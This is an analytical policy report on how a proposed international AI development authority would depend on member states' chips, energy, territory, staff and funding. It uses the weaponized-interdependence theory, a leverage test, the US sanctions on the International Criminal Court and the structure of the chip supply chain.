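# Dependence of an International AI Authority on Member States' Chips, Energy and Territory

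## What an international AI authority would be and what it would need

An international AI authority would be a body that several states set up to develop advanced AI together, or to hold most of the computing power needed to develop it. No such body exists. Researchers who propose one usually fear that rival companies and governments will rush to build systems nobody can control, and that the first country to build advanced AI will dominate the rest. They hope a single shared project would let its builders slow down and would prevent any one government from owning the AI it produces.

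Such an authority would own little of what it needed to operate. Its chips would come from a supply chain that crosses half a dozen countries, and its electricity from national grids. Its data centres would stand on some state's territory, and its engineers would be citizens of some state. Any of these states could refuse to cooperate. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "weaponized interdependence" for the general pattern in which a state with jurisdiction over the central points of a network uses them to spy on others or cut them off. For an AI authority, the practical question is whether its suppliers would have lasting power over it or lose that power once the authority has what it needs.

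### Inspecting AI and building it

Most of the international AI bodies that politicians discuss are inspectorates. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) briefly describes an AI version, in a scenario where the United States and China pause frontier development (work on the most capable systems) in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause each side declares its compute (the computing power of its AI chips), inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters.

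Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a much fuller text of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which aims to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until it is safe. States would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), slightly less than it took to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Within 120 days, states would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites open to inspection. They would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A council, at first just the United States and China,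 would set policy and provide the funding, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions.

Despite this reach, the clusters would stay with the states and companies that own them. The technical body would need inspectors, records, a budget and the right to enter sites. A state could weaken it by refusing entry, a problem arms-control agencies have faced for decades. But withholding chips or power would have little effect, because the body would have hardly any machines of its own. Only a body that trains models itself, or holds compute and lends it to approved users, has to keep large industrial sites running and replace their hardware every few years.

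Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes both kinds of body: an International AI Agency to set safeguards and monitor whether states keep them, and a separate American-led project to train frontier models. The first kind could also lead to the second. Scher and colleagues list creating a globally monitored AI development project among the conditions that might justify lifting their ban.

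The bodies that governments have founded or asked for so far are far from that point. The new World AI Cooperation Organization's stated aims are international cooperation and the global governance of AI (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). In May 2026 OpenAI backed an American-led body with China as a member, but its purpose would be standards and oversight (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026). In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking member states to agree by the next year on a framework with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

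### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed proposal on ownership and siting is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people do, and more cheaply. He models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He presents the note as work in progress, expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and does not currently plan to continue the research.

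Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. MacAskill adds the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because they are essential to chipmaking, which gives them "hard power when it comes to AI development". Other countries and very large companies could buy in later. Members would promise not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. Outsiders would receive a share of the profits and access to some of the models if they kept to the same limit, and would lose all AI-related trade if they broke it.

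Voting power would be based on equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. MacAskill reserves another 10% for all countries that respect the limit and offers the remaining 23% for sale in stages. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's overview of the work, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), states that other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States would make the day-to-day decisions.

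Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to its goals, when to deploy a model, and whether to amend the treaty. The United States and its eight co-founders together hold 67%, which is just enough. MacAskill's summary also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, so any four of the nine could block a major decision. The draft treaty in his appendix omits that second condition. Under the draft, the United States could override all eight co-founders by winning 15 percentage points of the vote from later buyers. If companies bought the whole 23% and their voteless shares dropped out of the count, the American share would rise to 67.5%, and the United States could make major decisions by itself.

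Formally, the Netherlands and South Korea would each have either a modest veto, shared with others, or almost no say in the project. The case for dependence as a check on the authority rests instead on what they can refuse to sell.

MacAskill proposes putting half of the project's compute in the United States and half in the other founding countries. He argues that American sites would make the deal more attractive to Washington, and that electricity there is generally cheaper than in the other likely founding countries and its supply easier to expand. He also wants every founder's leadership to have access to kill switches, and the trained models to be split among the founders in encrypted parts, in case the United States tries to take the whole project for itself.

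Scher and colleagues describe Taiwan as the producer of most of the world's AI chips, so it has more of the hard power that qualified the Netherlands or Japan than any of the four supply-chain founders. MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to raise the chance that China will take part, though Taiwan could apply to join later. This has a diplomatic logic, since a project that China shuns may end up racing against China. But the most important supplier would then have no founder's vote and no founder's access to the kill switches. China would be invited to join but not as a founder, on the presumption that the United States would not accept that. Belfield would include Taiwan as an ally. Scher and colleagues would copy the arrangement under which Taiwan treats the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as binding without being a party, and the IAEA inspects its facilities through a three-way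 agreement with the United States.

MacAskill expects supplier states to use their position when the authority is being founded. They could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines from the United States, or to sell them to China, unless Washington accepts an international project. He thinks such threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little. These threats work on a government that still wants something it lacks, so they may work much less well a few years later on an authority whose data centres are already full of chips.

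### Belfield's allied project

Belfield's version gives allies even less formal power. He imagines a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. He compares it with the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which allies shared the cost of the American-led F-35 and received technology and aircraft according to their contributions. He thinks voting or consensus is unlikely, because either could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. Washington would decide after notifying and consulting the others. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by its national security agencies. He considers spreading them over several countries but finds more drawbacks than benefits, because doing so would raise costs, weaken information security and make it harder to prove to rivals that no secret training run is under way.

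Allies would have the option of leaving. Belfield argues that the United States needs Dutch, Korean, Japanese and above all Taiwanese firms for its chips, and could use British and Canadian researchers and cheap Canadian, French or Scandinavian power. Allies could put these into a rival project, or at least slow an American one down. He rightly concedes that the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China, which would make it hard for them to leave. Still, his proposal is the clearest case of the dependence this report examines, since the allies' influence would rest almost entirely on what they could withhold.

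Other buyers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so Belfield proposes that the project's partners commit in advance to buying the next one. If the pilot went well, the remaining private and national projects could join, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership for a specified period.

### From a chip design to a running data centre

Engineers at a design company such as Nvidia lay out an AI chip's billions of transistors in software, then send the design file to a company that owns a semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab. For leading AI chips, that company is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. The fab builds the circuit layer by layer on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film, and then etch material away or add more. The finest patterns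 need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines for it. Processing one wafer takes hundreds of steps and several months.

Technicians then cut the wafer into separate chips and test them. A packaging plant mounts each working chip next to stacks of fast memory, so that it spends less time idle waiting for data. Server makers fit the packaged chips onto boards, and the boards into racks, together with ordinary processors, power supplies and network equipment. An operator installs the racks in a data centre and links them so that many thousands of chips can work on a single training run. Belfield notes that many of these steps have only one to three suppliers in the world, whereas each item covered by nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

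A site's size can be measured by the power it draws, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts at full load. If the rest of the server, the network and the cooling double that, a one-gigawatt site can power about 700,000 H100s. At the price Scher and colleagues give, those chips alone would cost about 22 billion dollars. Using their figure for the H100's speed, the site could reach MacAskill's 10²⁷ FLOP limit in 17 days at full theoretical speed, and perhaps in a month or two in practice.

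The chips need a lot of heavy equipment around them. High-voltage lines end at a substation, where transformers the size of a house lower the voltage. Batteries keep the site running through short power interruptions, and generators, if the site has enough of them, keep it running through longer ones. Pumps move coolant past the chips, and chillers or cooling towers remove the heat, which is where nearly all of that gigawatt ends up. Fibre-optic lines connect the site to the outside. Electricians, cooling technicians, network engineers and guards keep it operating around the clock, and the researchers who use it may be in another country.

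An authority at the frontier would need several such sites. Belfield expects a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, which he thinks possible by 2030, to take 5 gigawatts and tens of millions of H100-equivalents. This assumes chips that deliver several times more computing per watt than the H100, and the authority would have to keep buying better ones. He puts the cumulative investment at hundreds of billions of dollars. MacAskill expects the largest single run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and he wants the project to go 3 or 10 times beyond what companies would do without it. Under his siting rule, 2.5 gigawatts of a 5-gigawatt fleet would be on the territory of the eight smaller founders.

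### What the authority would need

Nobody has observed an authority of this kind losing a supplier, so the evidence about its dependence comes from theory, analogies with other organisations and the current supply chain. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals to govern compute remain conceptual or in early negotiation, and they rely on technical tools, such as reliable on-chip metering, that do not yet exist in a usable form.

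Physical facts allow rough estimates of how soon losing each input would harm the authority. An installed chip keeps working for years after its maker stops deliveries, but it shuts down within moments of a power cut that the site cannot cover.

| Input | Who controls it | How soon the authority would feel the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Firms and governments along the supply chain, chiefly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Months to years: installed chips keep running, but growth stops and failed parts go unreplaced |
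| Electricity | The host state, its grid operators and its fuel suppliers | Moments without backup; hours or days with batteries, generators and stored fuel |
| Sites | The host state, through its courts, police and armed forces | At once, if the host state seizes or closes them |
| Staff | The states whose citizens work there, and the companies that employ them | Days for the technicians who run the sites; months for researchers |
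| Money | Member governments and other shareholders | Weeks to months, depending on reserves; sooner for new chip orders |

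## How control of a supply becomes leverage

Leverage is the ability to change what the authority decides by credibly threatening to withhold something it needs. A state that could do great damage by cutting off a supply may still have little leverage. The authority might find a substitute in time, or decide that giving way would be worse than going without. It might also not believe the threat, if carrying it out would cost the supplier billions.

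### How a few companies end up in the middle

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) starts from the shape of economic networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or data centres, and the ties that carry money, goods or information between them. A few nodes, called hubs, have a huge number of ties, while most have very few.

A new company joining a network is slightly more likely to connect to a hub that already has many connections than to an obscure node, and over many such choices this small difference becomes large. Many services are also more useful the more people use them, so a bank that needs a messaging system picks the one other banks already have. Big providers can spread their costs over more customers, and they learn faster because they handle more business. Anyone who wants to replace a hub has to offer something better and persuade many users to switch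 at about the same time.

Companies build hubs because centralised systems are cheaper and because they want a monopoly. Governments later notice that they can use these hubs too, and Farrell and Newman describe two ways they do so. A government can read the information that passes through a hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everybody. It can also keep others from using the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Neither use is new. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications infrastructure behind world trade and made extensive plans to use it to disrupt enemy economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

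Only a state with legal or physical control over a hub can do either of these things. Most hubs are in rich countries, especially the United States, whose companies led the market when today's networks were growing. If the hubs are spread over several countries, their governments have to act together. A government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the company that runs the hub, and courts, voters or industries may object.

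### SWIFT and the internet

Farrell and Newman test the theory on two networks. One is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they did not want to depend on a system owned by the bank that later became Citibank. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. It held out until after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US Treasury issued subpoenas that were especially hard to resist because SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly used the data to trace terrorist finance. When the programme became public, European politicians protested, but most governments accepted it as long as the United States shared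 what it learned.

Iran's disconnection from SWIFT is an example of the chokepoint effect. In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself, and in March the European Union barred SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks. SWIFT disconnected them, and the later nuclear deal with Iran included their reconnection. Farrell and Newman treat this as evidence that the disconnection gave the United States and Europe bargaining power. It probably did, but Iran also faced an oil embargo and other financial sanctions in those years, so we can't tell from this case how much the disconnection contributed. The remark they quote from Iran's foreign minister is about sanctions in general.

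They also suggest that Washington might have struggled to use SWIFT against determined European opposition. But in 2018, after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and threatened new sanctions, SWIFT dropped key Iranian banks although the EU objected. SWIFT is based in Belgium, but American law could reach it because the banks that own and use it need access to the American market.

The internet has hubs too. About 97% of traffic between continents runs through roughly 300 cables, and by one estimate that Farrell and Newman cite, 70% of the world's web traffic passed through Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. American agencies collected enormous amounts of information from this traffic and from technology companies, but they mostly did not try to cut other countries off. Washington lacked the legal means to make internet companies exclude foreigners, as it could make banks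 do, and several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests. Farrell and Newman take this contrast as support for their claim about domestic institutions, but the support is only partial, because the United States might have left the chokepoint alone for strategic reasons even with the legal power to use it.

### Objections, and what happens when states overuse a hub

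The theory disputes an older, more hopeful view. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, political scientists who did much to found the study of interdependence, expected the global economy to have many hubs and the gaps between them to fill in. Nye also argued that states whose systems are entangled will hesitate to attack each other because they would damage themselves. Farrell and Newman reply that finance and the internet have become more centralised. But they chose two networks with very strong hubs, and they present the cases only as a test of whether the argument is plausible. They concede that it does not apply to the oil market, which has enough sellers that no government controls a single point of access.

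Farrell and Newman also expect targets to adapt. When the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, China's government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Western threats to exclude Russia from SWIFT made Russia interested in other payment systems. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued that American power over these networks would be most at risk if allies defected. Farrell and Newman agree, because it is allies that have their own hubs or could build them. The three later edited *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), which reprints the original article.

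*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turns the point about overuse into a formal model. A dominant country (the "hegemon") threatens to withhold inputs unless foreign firms accept a burden, such as paying it or joining its sanctions. A firm that complies bears the burden but keeps all its suppliers, while a firm that refuses avoids the burden but loses everything the hegemon controls. The hegemon can never extract more from a firm than the firm would lose without the hegemon's inputs.

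Other governments anticipate the hegemon's threats, so they subsidise home-made alternatives and discourage their firms from using its services. In the simplest version of the model, which is about financial services, every country ends up cutting itself off completely, and all of them are worse off than they would be without any coercion or any defence against it. That result assumes many identical small countries and only one state that can make threats. A less extreme lesson seems more likely to apply elsewhere. The hegemon does better if it can bind itself to limit its threats, for example through an international organisation, because other countries then keep buying from it.

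Suppliers of an AI authority would face a similar choice. The Netherlands or South Korea could threaten to stop deliveries whenever it liked, but each threat would give the authority another reason to pay for a substitute. If it instead accepted rules on when it may stop deliveries, it might stay indispensable for longer.

### Feeling a loss and being stuck with it

Keohane and Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes a country's sensitivity to an outside change from its vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much and how quickly the change hurts the country before it has had time to change its policies. Vulnerability is how much the change still hurts after the country has done what it can to adapt. For example, two countries might each import a third of their oil and suffer equally on the day that prices jump. If only one of them can switch to domestic wells at moderate cost, the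 other is far more vulnerable.

The AI authority's sensitivity to losing a supply can differ from its vulnerability. It would be extremely sensitive to a power cut, but its vulnerability would depend on whether it could bring in generators or move the work to another site. Losing every chip supplier would hardly hurt at first, but the authority might still have no good replacement several years later.

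Vulnerability matters more in a long dispute, but sensitivity matters when the other side needs an answer within a week. Sensitivity alone may be enough for a host state that wants to stop one particular training run.

### When the supplier is also a member

Much of the theory applies to an AI authority. The firms that make chips and chipmaking machines are subject to some government's orders, as American officials recognised when they pressed the Dutch government to restrict what ASML sells to China. A supplier state also needs a law under which it can block a private company's exports. The panopticon effect applies too, because a chipmaker knows how many chips the authority has ordered and a grid operator can see how much power each site draws. Their governments could use this to estimate how large a training run the authority could carry out. A founder with a seat on the governing board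 might learn this anyway, so the information would be worth more to a state such as Taiwan, which under MacAskill's plan would supply the project without being a founder.

Other parts fit badly. SWIFT has thousands of users and loses little when it expels a few dozen of them. The AI authority would be one customer, and if it held most of the world's advanced computing power, it would be by far its chipmakers' most important one, so losing it would hurt them badly. This relationship looks more like the dependence between two trading partners that Keohane and Nye studied. The lopsided network matters mainly because it determines whether the authority has other suppliers.

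Membership also gives a state reasons not to cut off the authority's supplies. Doing so would damage a project in which the state owns a share and from which it expects profits and access to models. It might breach a treaty, and the other members could suspend the state's votes. A member has less need for threats, too, since it can argue and vote.

A supplier state that threatens the authority is really threatening the other members, because they can change the authority's treaty and voting rules and its director can't. Under MacAskill's voting rules, the United States could take most decisions alone. A Dutch refusal to service lithography machines would then be a dispute between the Netherlands and the United States, and it could spread to all their other business, including trade, defence and intelligence.

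### A test for leverage

None of these authors offers a test that one can apply input by input. The test here is this report's own simplification, and it uses two lengths of time. Holdout time is how long the authority can keep working after a supply stops, and replacement time is how long it needs to get the same supply elsewhere or make it itself.

- A cut-off **bites** if replacement time is longer than holdout time.
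- It **works** if the authority would lose more from the cut-off than from conceding.
- It is **credible** if the supplier's own loss, including any retaliation, is smaller than the value of what it demands.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the authority can run for 12 months without new chips but needs 30 months to find another source. If each month of the 18-month gap costs it $5 billion, a cut-off costs $90 billion. The supplier demands that the authority delay a profitable model. The delay would cost the authority $50 billion, less than the cut-off, so it should concede. The threat is credible because the supplier values the delay at $40 billion and would lose $35 billion by cutting off the chips, $20 billion in sales and $15 billion from retaliation.

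If the authority had bought another 12 months' worth of spare chips, the gap would shrink to 6 months and the loss to $30 billion. The authority should then refuse the supplier's demand, even though the supplier controls as much of the market as before.

How long an authority could hold out without new chips depends heavily on its goal. If it only wanted to keep running its existing models, it could last a long time on the chips it has. It could hold out for much less time if it were trying to stay ahead of a rival, because it would fall behind as soon as its fleet stopped growing. Suppliers would therefore have more leverage over a project meant to be well ahead of everyone else, as in proposals such as MacAskill's, than over one without competitors.

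The credibility condition is better at ruling out leverage than at proving it exists, because it can count a threat as credible when the supplier would not carry it out. Once the authority has refused, the supplier gains nothing by carrying out the threat unless it expects the authority to change its mind or wants its future threats to be believed. Supplier states might also carry out threats that fail the condition, because governments sometimes act out of anger or to impress an audience at home. The condition is also hard to apply when the thing in dispute, such as control of a dangerous model, has no agreed value.

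### Why the last few per cent of a market matter so much

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman advised small trading countries not to do too large a share of their trade with any one great power. The model by Clayton and colleagues makes this advice more exact by also accounting for how easily a buyer can switch suppliers.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is 3 and one supplier's price rises by 1% compared with another's, buyers reduce their purchases from it by about 3% compared with the other. The standard formula for the effective cost of an input bought from several suppliers adds up a term for each of them, and each term is proportional to the share of the spending that the supplier receives. It then raises the sum to the power 1/(1 − σ). If suppliers with a combined share s disappear, the sum falls to (1 − s) of what it was. The effective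 cost therefore rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)).

With σ = 3 the exponent is −1/2, so losing half the market multiplies the effective cost by 1/√0.5, or 1.4. Losing 90% multiplies it by 3.2, and losing 99% by 10. Effective cost is the cost of getting the same usefulness from the remaining suppliers, including the drawbacks of using worse substitutes.

Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for goods and other services. Their values give quite different results:

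| Share of the market lost | σ = 1.78 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 7.9 times | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | about 370 times | 10 times | 2.5 times |

In finance, a coalition whose market share drops from 90% to 80% loses more than half of its power to raise costs. Clayton and colleagues therefore think that a little diversification can make countries much safer. They estimate that an alternative provider with 10% of the market would let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure from the American-led group.

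This would be less reassuring for an AI authority, because it would be a very large buyer, and a supplier with 10% of the world's advanced chip output could not come close to filling its orders. The formula leaves this out, since it assumes that the remaining suppliers will sell any amount at the old price. It also leaves out the time it takes to build a factory, and Clayton and colleagues list "time to build" among the things that future measures should include. For chips, the formula gives a rough idea of what the loss might be after years of adjustment, and the loss until then would be greater.

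Leverage also depends on whether suppliers act together. Suppose two countries each have 45% of a market in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 3. If one stops selling, the buyer's effective cost rises by a factor of 1.3, which is bearable. If both stop, it rises by a factor of 3.2.

The formula works only if σ is greater than 1, meaning the buyer can do without any one supplier at some price. As σ falls to 1, losing even a small supplier becomes as bad as losing them all. Some steps in chipmaking are probably like this. A fab can't make up for a missing lithography machine by buying more etching machines. ASML could therefore have great leverage over the authority even if it received only a tiny part of the authority's spending, so spending share would be the wrong measure of its leverage. The same would be true of a rare metal that a country such as China has put under export control,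 if engineers have no substitute for it.

### The sanctions on the International Criminal Court

No state has ever cut off an AI authority, but the United States is currently doing something similar to another international organisation. The International Criminal Court (ICC) prosecutes individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States is not one of its 125 member states, but the Court can prosecute citizens of non-members for crimes committed on a member's territory. The United States objects to this, and above all to the Court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

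National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* describes how the sanctions have expanded in steps. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order under emergency powers, and the Treasury sanctioned the Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The United States later added judges, other prosecutors and Palestinian human rights groups, and by the autumn of 2026 the list included 17 people. On 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the Court itself. American companies and citizens now need a licence to provide the Court with funds, goods or services. The Treasury issued four licences at the same time. The broadest covers the Court's everyday operations and expires on 7 April 2027.

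US sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) have already disrupted some judges' access to payment and online services. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* reports that the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost lost credit cards issued in the Netherlands and Canada and began to lose access to Amazon and Google services. The French judge Nicolas Guillou can't use any Visa or Mastercard. Neither lives under American jurisdiction, but their banks rely on American card networks and on access to dollars.

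Accounts of what happened to the Court's Microsoft services conflict. Khan reported that he had lost access to his work e-mail after the United States sanctioned him, and Microsoft denied the allegations. In November 2025 Vedomosti's *МУС отказался от ПО Microsoft на фоне риска введения санкций*, a Russian report based on the Dutch newspaper NRC, described the Court's decision to replace Microsoft's software. Microsoft told NRC that the Court was still a customer. In 2026 Geert-Jan Alexander Knops, a defence lawyer at the Court, said that Microsoft had ended the relationship because of the sanctions. Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* takes his claim from TASS, the state news agency of Russia, whose president the Court also wants to arrest. Knops may be right, but his statement is weak evidence that Microsoft made that decision.

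The Court's own decision is much better established. It chose openDesk, an open-source office package from the German company Zendis, which the German government supports to make public bodies less dependent on foreign software. The Court made this change about 11 months before the United States sanctioned it as an institution. In terms of the test, the Court shortened its replacement time for office software before the holdout time began to run. It could choose an existing substitute because many other organisations also need office software. An AI authority would have no comparable substitute for TSMC.

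Money is a harder problem for the Court. It employs around 900 people, and 1news.az's *Microsoft прекратила сотрудничество с МУС из-за санкций США* quotes Knops as saying that it now pays salaries and lawyers' fees in three-month instalments. Staff could therefore hold out for a while if a bank closed the Court's accounts. But replacing the bank could take much longer, because any bank big enough to handle contributions from 125 states is likely to need dollars. Knops doubts that EU protective measures would remove the risk for banks.

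*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) offers a reason why pressure on private firms can be so effective. A state can ask a firm for something that matters little to the firm but a lot to the state. For a large bank, the Court is a minor client, while losing access to the American financial system would be a disaster. The bank could therefore decide to drop the Court's account without disliking the Court or even receiving an order. Anyone trying to pressure an AI authority might find its insurers, banks and maintenance contractors easier to influence than its chipmakers.

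The American government has been careful about which supplies it stops. One of the four licences keeps communications and cloud services available, including e-mail, web hosting and video calls. Peter Harrell, a Georgetown University legal scholar quoted by Cybernews, thinks Washington wants to avoid strengthening Europe's campaign for digital independence. If so, the United States is behaving like the hegemon in the economists' model, which holds back to keep its customers. It may also simply be protecting American technology firms' sales.

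The test suggests that the threat would hurt the Court where payments are concerned, and the threat is clearly credible. The United States gets no services from the Court and pays nothing towards it, so it stands to lose only some business for American companies and some goodwill in Europe. Whether the threat works depends on how much conceding would harm the Court. But the judges can't make the concession Washington wants, which is to limit the Court's powers to nationals of member states. The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the Court, sets the limits of its jurisdiction, and only the member states can amend it.

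Washington seems to understand this. According to the State Department text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), the six-month licence gives member states time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns, and the government may adjust the licence depending on their progress. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls this an ultimatum. The member states opened their annual assembly in The Hague on 30 November 2026, after moving it from New York because of the sanctions and visa restrictions. The Reuters report *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) cites diplomats who saw no concrete plan to amend the statute and expected no agreement on reforms, though some thought members could clarify the Court's power over sitting leaders of non-member states. One mentioned an exemption for soldiers on international missions.

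The threat has at least got members talking about concessions that the Court could not make and has shown no wish to make. The warrant for Netanyahu still stands. An AI authority could divide in the same way. Its technical staff might want to resist a supplier's demand, while the governments that own the project, with other interests at stake, look for a compromise.

The biggest difference is that the United States has no stake in the Court. In MacAskill's project it would be the largest owner and host, so cutting off the project's supplies would also hurt the United States. It would be more likely to take over the project than to cut off its supplies.

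## Chips and the factories that make them

An AI authority would have fewer suppliers for chips than for anything else it needs, but a government that blocked its supply would have limited leverage. The authority would already own millions of working chips when a dispute began, and several governments along the supply chain could not cut it off without also hurting the makers of phones, cars and laptops.

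### Who controls each step

American companies design most AI chips, using software mainly from American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC makes nearly all of them with ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* explains why no other company builds these machines. A laser fires at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to about 220,000°C, producing light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so mirrors have to steer it through a vacuum. Each mirror has hundreds of layers a few nanometres thick, and only the German firm Zeiss makes them. The light source has more than 450,000 parts and comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, which works with the German laser maker Trumpf. ASML produces around 70 EUV machines a year. Canon has tried to replace the light with a stamp that presses the pattern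 into the wafer, but it has not stopped the stamps from wearing out.

The blank wafers and light-sensitive films come from several companies, most of them Japanese. These materials make up little of a chip's price, but a fab that ran out of the right film would have to stop production.

Each AI processor sits beside stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a common base, using a packaging process it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

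*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), gives shares for several of these steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, has more recent shares for other steps.

| Step | Leading firms | Home state | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | United States | Nvidia has over 60% of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, January 2026) |
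| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | United States | A few firms, mostly American |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% (Dylan) |
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss | Germany | 100% (Dylan) |
| Wafers and films | Shin-Etsu, Sumco and others | Chiefly Japan | Several firms |
| Fabs | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% of the most advanced processors (Negele and colleagues, 2025) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Three firms, with South Korea in the lead |
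| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | TSMC's CoWoS process leads |

The 92% share that Negele and colleagues give for Nvidia covers only graphics boards that plug into a computer. It leaves out chips such as Google's, so Epoch's lower figure is a better guide to what an authority could buy.

The Netherlands would have less power over the authority than Taiwan, contrary to what the table suggests. The authority would buy chips from Nvidia or another designer, Nvidia would buy from TSMC, and TSMC would buy from ASML. If the Dutch government stopped EUV deliveries to TSMC, it would slow the production of advanced chips for everyone, including phone makers. Taiwan could target the authority a little more precisely by forbidding TSMC to make Nvidia's chips unless Nvidia promised not to resell them to the authority. Only the United States, where the chip designers are based, could cut off the authority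 without affecting other customers, and it would be very unlikely to do that to a project it largely owned, such as MacAskill's.

### Why the shortage helps the sellers

Buyers want more AI chips than the industry can make. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) lists advanced processors, high-bandwidth memory, packaging and lithography as the bottlenecks. The shortage already affects how companies buy cloud capacity and what they charge for AI projects.

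Supplies of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are probably harder to expand quickly than the supply of processors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS capacity (TSMC's advanced packaging) in 2025, but a much smaller share of its advanced processors. An AI company that wants more processors can outbid a phone maker for space in TSMC's fabs, but high-bandwidth memory has hardly any buyers outside AI to outbid. Manufacturers can convert lines that make ordinary memory, but then laptop and phone makers run short. By May 2026, memory accounted for nearly two thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

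A shortage makes a threat to withhold chips more credible. A company that turns away its biggest customer normally loses a great deal of money, but in a shortage it can sell the same chips to another buyer, perhaps at a higher price. The $20 billion in lost sales in the previous section's invented example could shrink to almost nothing. The authority would also find it harder to protect itself by stockpiling, because other buyers would have an immediate use for every spare chip it held.

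South Korea does better on this measure than the table suggests. Because AI chips use nearly all high-bandwidth memory, a Korean export ban would affect AI companies and few others. But it would also affect the authority's rivals, unless Korea could track each stack of memory to its final buyer.

### Why a chip embargo acts slowly

Installed chips would keep running after deliveries stopped, so how long the authority could hold out depends partly on how long its chips last. AI hardware generally lasts several years, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the exact figure is disputed. Epoch AI assumes a typical life of 3 to 6 years for Nvidia's chips. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity, but an authority that couldn't buy newer ones would keep its existing ones longer. Its chips would also be fairly new, because the world's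 stock has grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of it.

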